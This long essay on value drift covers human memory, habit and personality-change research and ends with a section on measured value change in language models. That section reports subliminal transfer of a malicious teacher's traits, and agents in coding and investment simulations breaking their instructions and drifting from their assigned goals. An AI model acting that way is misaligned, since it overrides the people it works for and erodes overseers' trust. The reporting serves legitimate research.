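George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) ran the classic experiment on how people remember their earlier attitudes. High-school students gave their opinions on various issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. Some days later, they discussed busing in small groups of like-minded students. In each group, someone working with the researchers argued persuasively for the other side. Students on both sides shifted a long way towards the opposing view.

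The researchers then asked the students to reproduce their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had not joined a discussion recalled their answers quite accurately. The others remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, those who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position.

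Later studies have found the same kind of error, though with other topics and methods. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams (2018) had people read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective punishment. Readers whose beliefs shifted tended to misremember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones. Gregory Markus (1986) covered a longer period by asking members of an American panel in 1982 to recall political attitudes that they had reported in 1973. On most issues, the recollections were closer to what they thought in 1982 than to what they had said in 1973. (Some of this may come from giving both answers in the same interview, in the same mood and with the same understanding of the question.)

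These studies show that people's memories of their past views shift towards their present views, as they must for drift to stay hidden in the toy model, but not how fast this happens from year to year. In Goethals and Reckman's experiment, memory shifted most of the way to a very different new opinion within one session, which is faster than any rate considered in the model. But that opinion was about a school issue, and people may remember their past feelings better when the subject is central to their lives.

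People sometimes remember their past selves as more different from their present selves than they were. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades, but students who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time, which made it look as if they had improved. Ross proposed that people reconstruct their past by starting from the present and adjusting for how much they think they ought to have changed. They would then assume they were always the same if little seems to have happened, but that they used to be different if they have been through a course or a pandemic.

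Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, found that people's accounts of how their traits change over a lifetime resemble the averages from panel studies. They think this is because people share beliefs about how everyone changes at a certain age. Someone who says they became more reliable in their thirties may be describing what they believe about people in their thirties, and could be right without having observed the change in themselves.

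In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, 124 British students rated the importance of various values to them in the past, present and future. How strongly they preferred consistency made no reliable difference to how much change they saw in themselves.

### The end-of-history illusion

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will change little. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion. More than 19,000 people took part in their studies, which covered personality, preferences and Schwartz's values. Some participants said what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change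 than those ten years older remembered.

But these were different people, and if recollections exaggerate change, roughly accurate predictions can look too small. Suppose a woman rates her life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 today and expects it to be 8 in ten years. Ten years later, she rates it at 7 again but remembers having been at 5. She remembers twice as much change as she predicted, so she seems to have underestimated how much she would change, when she actually overestimated it because her rating didn't change.

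Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this. For personality, they compared the recollections with changes measured in an American panel and found them similar in size. However, noise inflates measured change. Suppose a person's true score is always 5, but on any given day they are equally likely to give a 4 or a 6. Two ratings made years apart will differ by 2 points half the time, so the average size of the measured change is 1 point. If the same person rates their present and future selves in one sitting, the same mood affects both ratings, and they correctly predict no change. They would still appear to have underestimated change by 1 point.

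Harris and Busseri (2019) used a three-wave American panel in which people rated their past, present and expected future life satisfaction. This let them compare each person's predictions and recollections with the ratings that person gave at the time. They questioned whether the illusion holds for life satisfaction at all. The two sides debated this in print in 2020, and Quoidbach and colleagues maintained that people's life satisfaction will change more than they think. How researchers measure change matters a great deal here. If one person's satisfaction rises by 2 and another's falls by 2, the average change is 0, but the average size of the changes is 2. Averaging the sizes avoids this cancellation but brings back the problem of noise.

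One of Gutral and colleagues' studies found the opposite of the illusion for some traits. Students expected to become more dependable and self-disciplined over the next ten years, by about one point on a seven-point scale, while other students reported a rise of only a quarter of a point over the previous ten. Each group had only about 70 students, so this is weaker evidence than a study of 19,000 people, but it suggests that people do foresee change where they expect to mature.

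The original work's findings on values are the most relevant to value drift, and results on life satisfaction can't settle whether the illusion holds for values. Even if it does, the illusion concerns how much people expect to change. Someone who expects no change is less likely to write to their future self or keep a diary. But the people in these studies readily said they had changed in the past, so they were not blind to change in general.

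### Eighteen interviews

Jurczyk's thesis included interviews with eighteen effective altruists about how their values and involvement had changed. Interviews can reveal what a questionnaire misses. One interviewee, for example, had come to value their health and sanity more. On a questionnaire that scores each value relative to the others, this person would simply have seemed less altruistic.

But eighteen people are too few to show how common drift is, and people who have lost interest in the movement are harder to recruit. Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether drift goes unnoticed, because interviewees can describe only the changes they have noticed. Jurczyk had no earlier measurements to compare with their accounts. Given what Goethals and Reckman found, some interviewees may have changed more than they remembered. Others may have revised their memories to fit a story about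 burnout or growing up, much as the students on the study-skills course revised theirs.

The panel studies also rely on self-report, but they at least have each person's earlier answers. They can still miss a change in what the words mean to people. Someone in the Dutch panel might rate being "helpful" equally important in 2008 and 2020 but mean something less demanding by it the second time. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that respect for tradition and social order may have meant something different to Germans who had protested under the threat of nuclear war. To find such changes, researchers would have to ask people what they would do in particular cases, or watch what they do.

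### Many small influences or a few large events

Even a perfect measurement of how far someone's values moved in twelve years would not show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Suppose two women's concern for strangers falls by 1.2 points each. One loses 0.1 points a year. The other stays the same for five years, then loses all 1.2 points in the months after a divorce. Surveys at the beginning and end would give the same result for both. Surveys every two or three years could show the difference if the answers had no noise, but one person's answers can easily vary by half a point for no lasting reason.

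A gradual decline in a group's average also doesn't show that its members changed gradually. If a thousand people each go through one sudden drop, at different times over the twelve years, their average will still fall gradually. The straight lines researchers fit to panel data describe such a group just as well as one in which everyone drifts slowly.

Leijen and colleagues list studies of value change after earthquakes, terrorist attacks, emigration and becoming a parent. Wright and colleagues write that life events have small and inconsistent average effects on personality traits. This leaves room for small influences to matter but isn't evidence that they do, because an event's effects can cancel out in the average if it makes some people more caring and others less.

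A single event may also change values through many small influences. Having a child, for example, brings several thousand evenings at home, new friends at the school gate and a reason to worry about money. If a parent comes to care more about security, the birth may have changed their values directly, or it may have started a long series of small changes. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure people every few weeks, from well before the birth until years after it, and see whether most of the change came at once or kept growing. Even that would show only the timing. Trials that randomly assign people to a new habit can give better evidence about the cause, but nobody can randomly assign people to a marriage, a city or a career.

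## Habits adopted on purpose

Many people set themselves small tasks, such as greeting a stranger once a week, because they want to change. Researchers can also randomly assign people tasks like this, which they can't do with marriage. People choose these habits, so they have more control over them than over most small influences, though they may have less control over how the habits affect them.

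### Becoming just by doing just acts

Aristotle argues in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practising. They become builders by building, and "we become just by doing just acts". Repetition changes people, although it cannot train a stone to rise, even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times. It can also make people worse, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. By this reasoning, the loan officer is practising something every time she approves a loan, whether or not she thinks of it as practice.

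Aristotle argues that people can do just acts without yet being just, much as they can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion. A just person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Aristotle also thinks that feelings reveal the difference, since a temperate person gives up a bodily pleasure gladly, while someone who resents giving it up is still self-indulgent. So a person can perform the acts for some time before holding the value.

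When someone adopts a habit to acquire a value they don't yet hold, their reason for practicing it is not obvious. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, discusses someone who sets out to appreciate classical music but can't yet act from a love of it. If they listened only for the sake of something they already cared about, such as a good grade, they would have no reason to prefer loving music to just passing the course. Callard's solution is a "proleptic" reason, which combines what appeals to the person now with the value they are trying to acquire. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes Callard's example of a student who may have to promise herself chocolate to keep listening, but who would reject any shortcut to a good grade that didn't also help her appreciate music.

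Katsafanas doubts that deliberately learning to love an activity calls for a special kind of reason. He used to detest running, though he liked being outside and clearing his mind, and he deliberately kept at it until he loved it. Ordinary reasons were enough at every stage. Running became easier, so he had less reason to avoid it, and he discovered new pleasures, such as continuing when tired. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them.

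Whoever is right about reasons, Katsafanas's story shows how a repeated act can gradually create a value. He wanted that to happen, but someone who took up running only to lose weight could go through the same stages and end up arranging their life around it without having chosen to care about running. Even Callard's student has chosen only the direction of her change. She can't fully judge that change until she has acquired the taste she is aiming for, and by then she will be using that taste to judge it.

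### When the reward loses its worth

A habit can also form without any new value. Psychologists who study animals check for this with a devaluation test, in which they spoil the reward and see whether the animal keeps working for it. In an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. Adams then put some of the rats off the pellets by making them ill after they had eaten some. When the rats got the lever back, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn afresh that pressing it brought something nasty. Among the rats put off the pellets, those that had earned 100 now pressed less than rats whose pellets he had not spoiled, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Apparently, the less practised rats had been pressing to get pellets, while the sight of the lever was enough to make the others press.

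David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people at a cinema popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of it if it was stale. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much either way, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When people watched music videos in a meeting room instead, even those with a strong habit ate less of the popcorn if it was stale.

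These people had formed their habits before the study began. Researchers have had less success creating such habits in the laboratory. In five experiments by Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), longer training did not make people more likely to keep responding for a reward that was no longer worth anything. A study by Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) in four laboratories also found no overall effect of the amount of training. But in a study by Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019), people practised pressing particular keys in response to particular pictures, then had to learn new keys for some of them. When forced to answer very quickly, they often pressed the old key, but with a little more time they mostly avoided the mistake. So people do seem to form habits through practice, but they can often override them if they have a moment to think. Laboratory training also lasts only a few days,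 far less than the years people can spend forming a habit such as eating popcorn at the cinema.

The devaluation test alone can't show whether a behavior is a habit or reflects a new value. Suppose a man runs every morning to lower his blood pressure, and his doctor then tells him that running doesn't affect it. If he keeps running, he may be doing so out of habit, or he may have come to love running. Changing his situation would help distinguish the two, because values apply across many situations, while habits depend on familiar ones.

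| Why he runs | If running no longer helps his health | If he moves to another city |
|---|---|---|
| For his health | He stops | He starts again if it still helps |
| From habit alone | He carries on | He will probably stop |
| Because he loves running | He carries on | He looks for a new route |

A habit adopted on purpose is weak evidence that the person still holds the value behind it. Someone may go on volunteering every Thursday long after they have stopped caring about the people they help, and the habit would hide the loss from everyone, including them. We would learn more from Aristotle's question of whether they are glad to be there than from their attendance.

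### How long habits take to form

Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to choose a simple act, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch, and do it every day for twelve weeks. They regularly rated how automatic the act felt. Their ratings typically rose quickly, then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted this pattern well, the median time to get 95% of the way to the plateau was 66 days. The times ranged from 18 to 254 days, though those longer than the 84-day study are projections. Missing one day made little difference.

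If someone gets 95% of the way to a fully formed habit in 66 days, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap each day, they close about 4.4% of it daily and are halfway there after about 15 days. Much of the change therefore comes early, when the act is still new and the person presumably thinks about it most. Any effect the act has on their values may continue for years after they stop paying attention to it.

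Ben Singh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found that the median time to form a habit was about two months. The averages were higher, between three and a half and five months, because some people took very long. The time also depends on the act. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) analysed records of gym visits and of hospital staff washing their hands, and found that the gym habit typically took months to form, while the hand-washing habit took weeks.

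These studies measured how automatic or predictable an act had become, not whether people came to care about it more. Bas Verplanken and Jie Sui (2019) found that people were more likely to regard their habits as part of who they were when the habits were related to important goals or values. That is compatible with Aristotle's view, but it doesn't show that the habits came before the values. Someone who cares about the environment will probably recycle and consider recycling typical of them, even if recycling had no part in making them care.

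Enjoyment may affect which habits last. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to personal resolutions across time, culture, and goal domains*, followed people's New Year's resolutions for a year. People set resolutions for some later benefit, but how much they experienced pursuing the goal as an end in itself better predicted whether they kept to it. If enjoyment does have this effect, the habits that survive for years will tend to be those that people enjoyed from the start or came to value for their own sake.

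### Trials of small tasks

Several trials have had people try to change a personality trait through small, repeated acts. For *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), Hudson and Fraley ran two 16-week experiments in which they randomly assigned some students to set weekly goals. This made no difference in one experiment, but in the other, students who learned to make specific if-then plans changed more than the control group. "Invite two friends to lunch on Tuesday" seems to be a better goal than "be more social", which is hard to act on and too vague for people to tell whether they have failed.

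Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, offered 377 students a list of prepared challenges every week for 15 weeks. For someone who wanted to be more extraverted, an easy challenge might be saying hello to someone new, and a harder one might be asking that person two questions about themselves. Each week, the students reported which challenges they had completed and rated their own personalities.

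Students who completed more challenges for extraversion, conscientiousness or emotional stability increased more in that trait. A student who completed 30 extraversion challenges would be expected to rise by 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while one who completed none would fall by about 0.14. That is a difference of roughly 0.3, or about 0.01 per challenge. Harder challenges were not followed by more growth overall, which gives some support to the idea that small acts can matter. But students who accepted more challenges without completing more of them tended to decline in most traits relative to their peers.

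The study had no control group, though. Students who were already becoming more outgoing may have found the challenges easier to complete, which would make it look as if the challenges caused the change. The figure of 0.01 per challenge also comes from fitting a straight line, so it can't show whether the thirtieth challenge had as much effect as the first.

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a smartphone app with 1,523 people, some of whom waited a month before using it. The app's chatbot contacted people twice a day and gave them small tasks and feedback. Those who had the app reported more change than those on the waiting list. People who wanted to increase a trait reported a rise of 0.52 standard deviations, and their friends, relatives or partners reported a rise of 0.35.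 People who wanted to decrease a trait reported a fall of 0.58, but observers reported a fall of only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

The observers' ratings make it harder to dismiss the result as wishful thinking. They also contrast with Nguyen and colleagues' study of students, whose acquaintances didn't agree with them about how they had changed. An app that targets one trait may produce a change that is easier for others to see. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, the most popular goal was to reduce negative emotions. That would explain why observers saw less of the decreases, since it is easier for friends to see someone talking to strangers than worrying less.

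But everyone had access to the app after the first month, so there was no comparison group for the full three months or the follow-up. Many participants also dropped out. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the same trial, used the 552 people who completed the questionnaire at the end of the programme, 36% of those who began. People who felt they were making no progress may have been more likely to leave. Friends may also have known what the participants were trying to change.

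*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) combined the results of interventions meant to help people change their personalities. Its supplement reports an average change of about 0.22 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.43. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* also describes the effects as small and varied.

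A newer trial raises the question of whether acting differently is what changes a trait. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, gave 165 adults eight weekly training sessions with daily tasks in between. They measured traits with questionnaires and with a reaction-time test of how closely people associate themselves with a trait, on which it is harder to give the answer one thinks one should. On average, people behaved in a more extraverted way after the training, and their extraversion rose on both measures. But the people whose behaviour changed most were not the ones whose view of themselves changed most. For emotional stability, changes in weekly experience predicted changes on the questionnaire but not on the reaction-time test. One would expect a clearer connection if acts create traits in the way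 Aristotle thought they create virtues.

These trials all studied traits. Someone may become more talkative without caring more about other people, or better organised without changing what they are organising for. Agreeableness comes closest to a value, because it includes compassion. Only 70 of Hudson and colleagues' students chose to work on it. The estimated effect of completing challenges on agreeableness was similar to the effects on extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, but the agreeableness estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

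Sharon Arieli and colleagues (2014) did measure values in their study of the thirty-minute exercise mentioned earlier, whose effects lasted four weeks. They designed the exercise to make people care more about helping others, and it raised the importance people gave to doing so. But it was a single session of reading and writing. A trial of whether a habit changes values would assign some people to do one small kindness a day for three months and measure their values before, after, and a year later. It should measure all their values, including those nobody was trying to change, to detect side effects.

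### A donation log

In a hypothetical example, a woman who wants to become more generous starts logging every donation in a spreadsheet. At first she cares only about what the money does. But each entry is slightly satisfying, and as a side effect she comes to care about the log for its own sake, a little more each time.

She has £20 to give each month. A single gift of £20 does 20 units of good and produces one log entry. Ten gifts of £2 produce ten entries but do only 18 units of good, because of card fees. Suppose she always gives each unit of good a weight of 1, while the weight she gives each entry starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with every entry she makes. After 22 monthly gifts, the single gift still scores slightly higher, at 20.22 to 20.20. After 23, the ten small gifts score higher, at 20.30 to 20.23, so she switches to them. She now makes ten entries a month instead of one, and over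 the next year the weight of an entry rises from 0.23 to 1.43. She would then give up more than a unit of good for one more entry.

She still cares about the good as much as she did at the start, so if she asked herself whether she had stopped caring about the recipients, she could honestly say no. But she has drifted in Jurczyk's hierarchical sense, because she now ranks something else alongside her original value. The spreadsheet doesn't help her notice this. It shows that she gives ten times as often as she used to, which she will probably take as evidence that the plan is working.

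The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that recording can both help and harm. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) combined 138 experiments and found that getting people to monitor their progress made them more likely to reach their goals, especially if they physically recorded it. Jordan Etkin (2016) found that measuring activities such as walking and reading led people to do more of them but enjoy them less. The woman's log might therefore have turned giving into a chore, rather than a game as in the example. Either way, it would have increased her donations and changed her reasons for making them.

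She could use a devaluation test to find out which had happened. Suppose she learned that one of her charities was wasting its money. If she kept giving to it so as not to spoil the log, the log would have become a goal in itself. She could also put some cash in a collecting tin and not write it down. If the donation felt wasted because she hadn't recorded it, that would also suggest she had come to value the log for its own sake.

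### Safeguards

In *Cached Selves*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Salamon and Rayhawk worry that the brain treats whatever a person has said or done as evidence of who they are. They list strategies for limiting this, without recommending any of them. One is to avoid petitions and other statements made under social pressure. Another is to tell people in advance that one often changes one's mind, so that changing it later is easier.

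In 2021, one of them added a warning that most studies of priming (in which a brief cue affects what people do next) had probably failed to replicate. The writer still used many of the strategies and found them useful, but said that nobody should adopt them because of those studies. The post is mainly about commitment and consistency rather than priming, but the evidence for those effects has weakened too. In a study by Vaidis and colleagues across 39 laboratories, students who argued against their own view changed it just as much when they were told to argue as when they were free to refuse.

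That result is a problem for the strategy Salamon and Rayhawk call "Treat $1 like a gun", which is to regard anything done for a small incentive as if it had been done at gunpoint. The strategy comes from a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was interesting. Those paid $1 were later more likely than those paid $20 to call the task interesting themselves, supposedly because $1 didn't seem enough to explain the lie. But if people's views shift even when they know they had no choice, recognising the pressure may not protect them.

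The other strategies vary in how well they fit the experiments. "Positive hypocrisy" means acting like the person one wishes one were. Participants in the trait trials did roughly this, with modest success. Changing the context of a decision, for example by travelling, is consistent with the popcorn study. Getting comfortable with lying, so that one feels no need to believe one's own false claims, looks risky because selfish lies grew in the experiment with jars of pennies. Salamon and Rayhawk also suggest listing the pressures on one's beliefs and compensating for them. This may be difficult, since warnings about biased writing assistants and sycophantic chatbots did not reliably reduce their influence.

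Advice for effective altruists who want to avoid value drift includes letters to one's future self, reviews once or twice a year, like-minded friends and binding commitments such as a donation pledge. Researchers have tested binding commitments, though for behaviour rather than values. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. This doesn't show whether a pledge to give would keep anyone generous.

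The evidence for dated records is less direct. Goethals and Reckman's experiment shows that a record can reveal a change that people don't remember. To find out whether keeping a record also protects people, researchers would have to ask half of a group to write down their values and reread them every year, then see whether that half noticed more changes than the other half or reversed more of the ones they disliked.

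The contents of the record probably matter a good deal. If the loan officer asks herself "Am I living up to my values?", she compares her behaviour with the values she has now, and in week 69 she might easily pass. A better test would be to judge her first week's applicants again every six months, preferably with a friend keeping the original decisions where she can't revise them. In the toy model, a drift of 0.001 a day would reach about 0.18 by the first of these reviews, which is above her threshold of 0.1, so she would notice it. At ten times that speed, her concern would already have fallen by 1.8.

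Outside observers have a mixed record, judging by the app trial and Nguyen and colleagues' study. An observer would probably do better if the loan officer asked a specific question, such as whether she now talks about borrowers differently, than if she asked whether she has changed. Like-minded friends may be changing too, like her colleague.

Someone who adopts a habit on purpose can take a further precaution. When the woman starts her donation log, she could write down its purpose and plan to stop logging, but not giving, for one month each year. If her donations fell during that month, the log might only have been reminding her to give, in which case a calendar reminder should bring them back up. If they stayed low even with the reminder, she would have reason to think she had been giving partly for the sake of the log.

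## Measured value change in language models

Researchers can question earlier versions of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can do the same with the loan officer and have her judge today's applicants as she would have in her first week. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training changes in thousands of small updates. Researchers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few hundred updates, then put the same questions to every copy. The oldest copy still answers as it did when it was saved, which gives researchers a fixed standard of comparison.

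People disagree about whether a model values anything. Researchers can measure change without settling this, as long as the model favours some things over others across many questions and tasks and they can see whether that pattern shifts.

The pattern can shift in two ways. Training can change the weights, and that change lasts until someone trains the model again. The context can also change while the weights stay the same. The context is the text the model is working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and a record of what it has already done. A long context can change a model's answers substantially, but the change ends when someone clears the context. Rahman and colleagues made a similar distinction in people between a lasting hierarchy of values and the values active during a particular judgement. It is hard to tell which of the two has changed in a person, but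 with a model one can find out by starting a new conversation.

### Stances picked up in training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small open models through the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

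The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. When one of the models was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The results differed because about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People use these collections to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in stance were a side effect.

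Many tiny updates clearly added up to a large change here. But the change was fast and then levelled off, as one would expect from imitation. Once a model's answers are neutral about as often as its examples are, another neutral example barely changes it.

The second stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give the one that a judge preferred. Bhatia and colleagues found that it mostly left stances where fine-tuning had put them. In the popular collections they used, the chosen and rejected answers differed in length or tone much more than in the values they expressed. If both answers support immigration, learning to prefer one of them gives the model little reason to change its stance. (The changes were not all tiny, though. With one training method, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.27.)

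To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation raised the model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were labelled as preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards them, because fine-tuning had made such answers rare. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, left the stances almost unchanged. It penalises a model for moving away from where it stood at the start of the stage. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the stances moved further.

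A stance on immigration is narrower than a value. The neutral answers are also ambiguous evidence of a change in values, because WildChat's examples came from a chatbot known for avoiding controversy. A model that copies them may have learned to avoid controversy without caring any less about immigrants.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The WildChat examples at least mentioned immigration, but in subliminal learning, a reader would find nothing in the training data to connect with the change. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, also comes to prefer owls.

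*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured how this builds up. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more probable the list was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. On average the lists leaned towards the teacher's preference, though individual lists could lean the other way. A list's lean only weakly predicted the change from a single update on that list, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by lean and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average lean and its copy's total drift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

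So no single list needs to have a reliable effect, as long as the bias the lists share outweighs the fluctuations over all of training.

The jump from 0.05 to 0.8 looks more dramatic than it is, because averaging over groups removes a lot of noise. An intervention gives better evidence that the accumulated movement matters. In another version of the experiment, the teacher was malicious, and 29.55% of the trained model's answers were malicious. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting outside a narrow band around the starting point, that fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

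These were small models, and someone had biased the teacher on purpose. The effect was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models. Still, none of the lists mentioned owls, and this is probably the clearest case of influences that are almost undetectable individually adding up to a change in what a system prefers.

### Losing hold of a goal

Studies of long tasks track how an agent (a model that can take actions, such as buying shares or editing files) behaves as its context fills up, without changing its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one set of runs, they gave the agent the goal of minimising carbon emissions, but instructed it to pursue profit first as a means to that end, then return to the emissions goal.

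Most agents were worse at switching back the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 rounds, or about 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It largely failed to sell the polluting shares it already held, but only in the hardest version, where messages and news during the second phase also favoured profit. The other agents also drifted more by failing to undo old choices than by making wrong new ones.

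When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they emptied the context but left the agent with the same shares, drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. The drift seemed to come from the record of the agent's own earlier trades, whose pattern it tended to continue. This resembles a habit, except that wiping the record ends it at once. The original goal was in the instructions the whole time, so an agent can apparently drift even with its exact goal written in front of it.

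*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With profit as the assigned goal and messages favouring lower emissions, none of the newer models drifted over 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued its drift, even though they had not drifted on their own. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

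### Drifting towards trained values

Whether a model resists pressure on its values may depend on which value the pressure favors. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that put one value above another, such as efficiency above security, and then 12 programming tasks in random order. Some runs included comments in the code favoring the opposite priority.

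GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke instructions that went against security or privacy much more readily than instructions that protected them. In the clearest case, GPT-5 mini began by putting efficiency first as instructed, but by the ninth task it was choosing security in every run. Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted in that case but did drift in others. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted the other way in one setting, from privacy towards usefulness.

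Violations tended to rise as the work went on. The order of tasks was random, so harder tasks at the end can't explain this. But the agents had also read more arguments by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of longer work from the effect of more persuasion. Violations also rose in some runs without any arguments, but a second check found no sign that the agents had planned them, so they may have been mistakes.

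These results don't clearly show value drift. If GPT-5 mini acquired security as a value in training, that value may not have changed, and a recent instruction may simply have lost its influence. A nurse told to hurry patients through might comply for a week and then go back to taking her time. Her employer would see drift, although she would be returning to what she already valued. This tendency could still be harmful, because, as Saebo and colleagues point out, somebody who knows a model's values could use invented concerns to steer it.

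Agents' positions can also shift when they aren't pursuing a goal. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated positions before and after debates or long reading. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Reading alone had a smaller effect. After reading texts from the opposing side, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions, the most of any model. For some of these texts, the shift grew as the model read more.

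When one model repeatedly tried to persuade another, the second model's stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while the actions it chose in related tasks changed more slowly and kept changing. Attitudes changed before actions, perhaps because the attitudes were the subject of the argument, whereas Aristotle and Bem would have expected actions to change first. But the debates were about questions on which different models often disagree, which probably made positions easier to shift.

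### When little changes

Other studies have found much less movement. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 simulated people, each with the background and values of a real participant in the World Values Survey. Each simulated person had about six conversations on topics such as the retirement age. After every conversation, the software updated a summary of what the person had discussed and how it might have affected them, and carried the summary into the next conversation. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the simulated people drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B.

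These figures are low partly because more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, so they could not be counted as losing them later. The researchers also compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would have looked smaller than it was.

The group as a whole ended up far from its assigned values. Middling positions on both of the survey's main scales were assigned to 19.8% of the characters, but only 13.0% held such positions at the end with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma. Far too few characters drifted to explain this gap, so most of it must have been there from the start. Someone who compared only the assigned and final values would have mistaken the whole gap for drift.

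Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift in short conversations levels off. At each turn, they measured how much a small open model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, their fixed reference. Larger gaps tended to shrink more by the next turn, which they took as a sign of a restoring force. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which the gap settled, in one case from 20.4 to 17.6 on their scale.

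The levelling off is useful evidence, but it can occur without a restoring force. Suppose a coin toss sets the gap at either 18 or 22 on every turn. The gap then falls by 2 on average after a 22 and rises by 2 on average after an 18, although nothing pulls it toward 20. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish what they measured, a model losing track of information in its context, from a change in its values.

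*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured preferences more directly by having models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as $3,000 and a car, with each pair shown in both orders. The preferences of older models such as GPT-4o mini barely changed over ten checks as text about software engineering filled the context. That text gave the models no reason to change, so the result mainly shows that a longer context alone did little to alter their preferences. Arike and colleagues' filler test suggests the same.

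A model's preferences can be steady in one setting but different in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on their deployment context. In this respect, models look like fragmented agents. Someone who compared a model in one role with the same model a month later in another could easily mistake a difference between situations for a change over time.

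### Whether models can report the change

At the end of each run with the investment fund, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal. The answers matched the trades fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs, often describing a mixture of the two goals. An agent that gives profit as its goal when its instructions call for lower emissions is honest in a sense, because it describes its present behaviour correctly, but it hasn't noticed the change.

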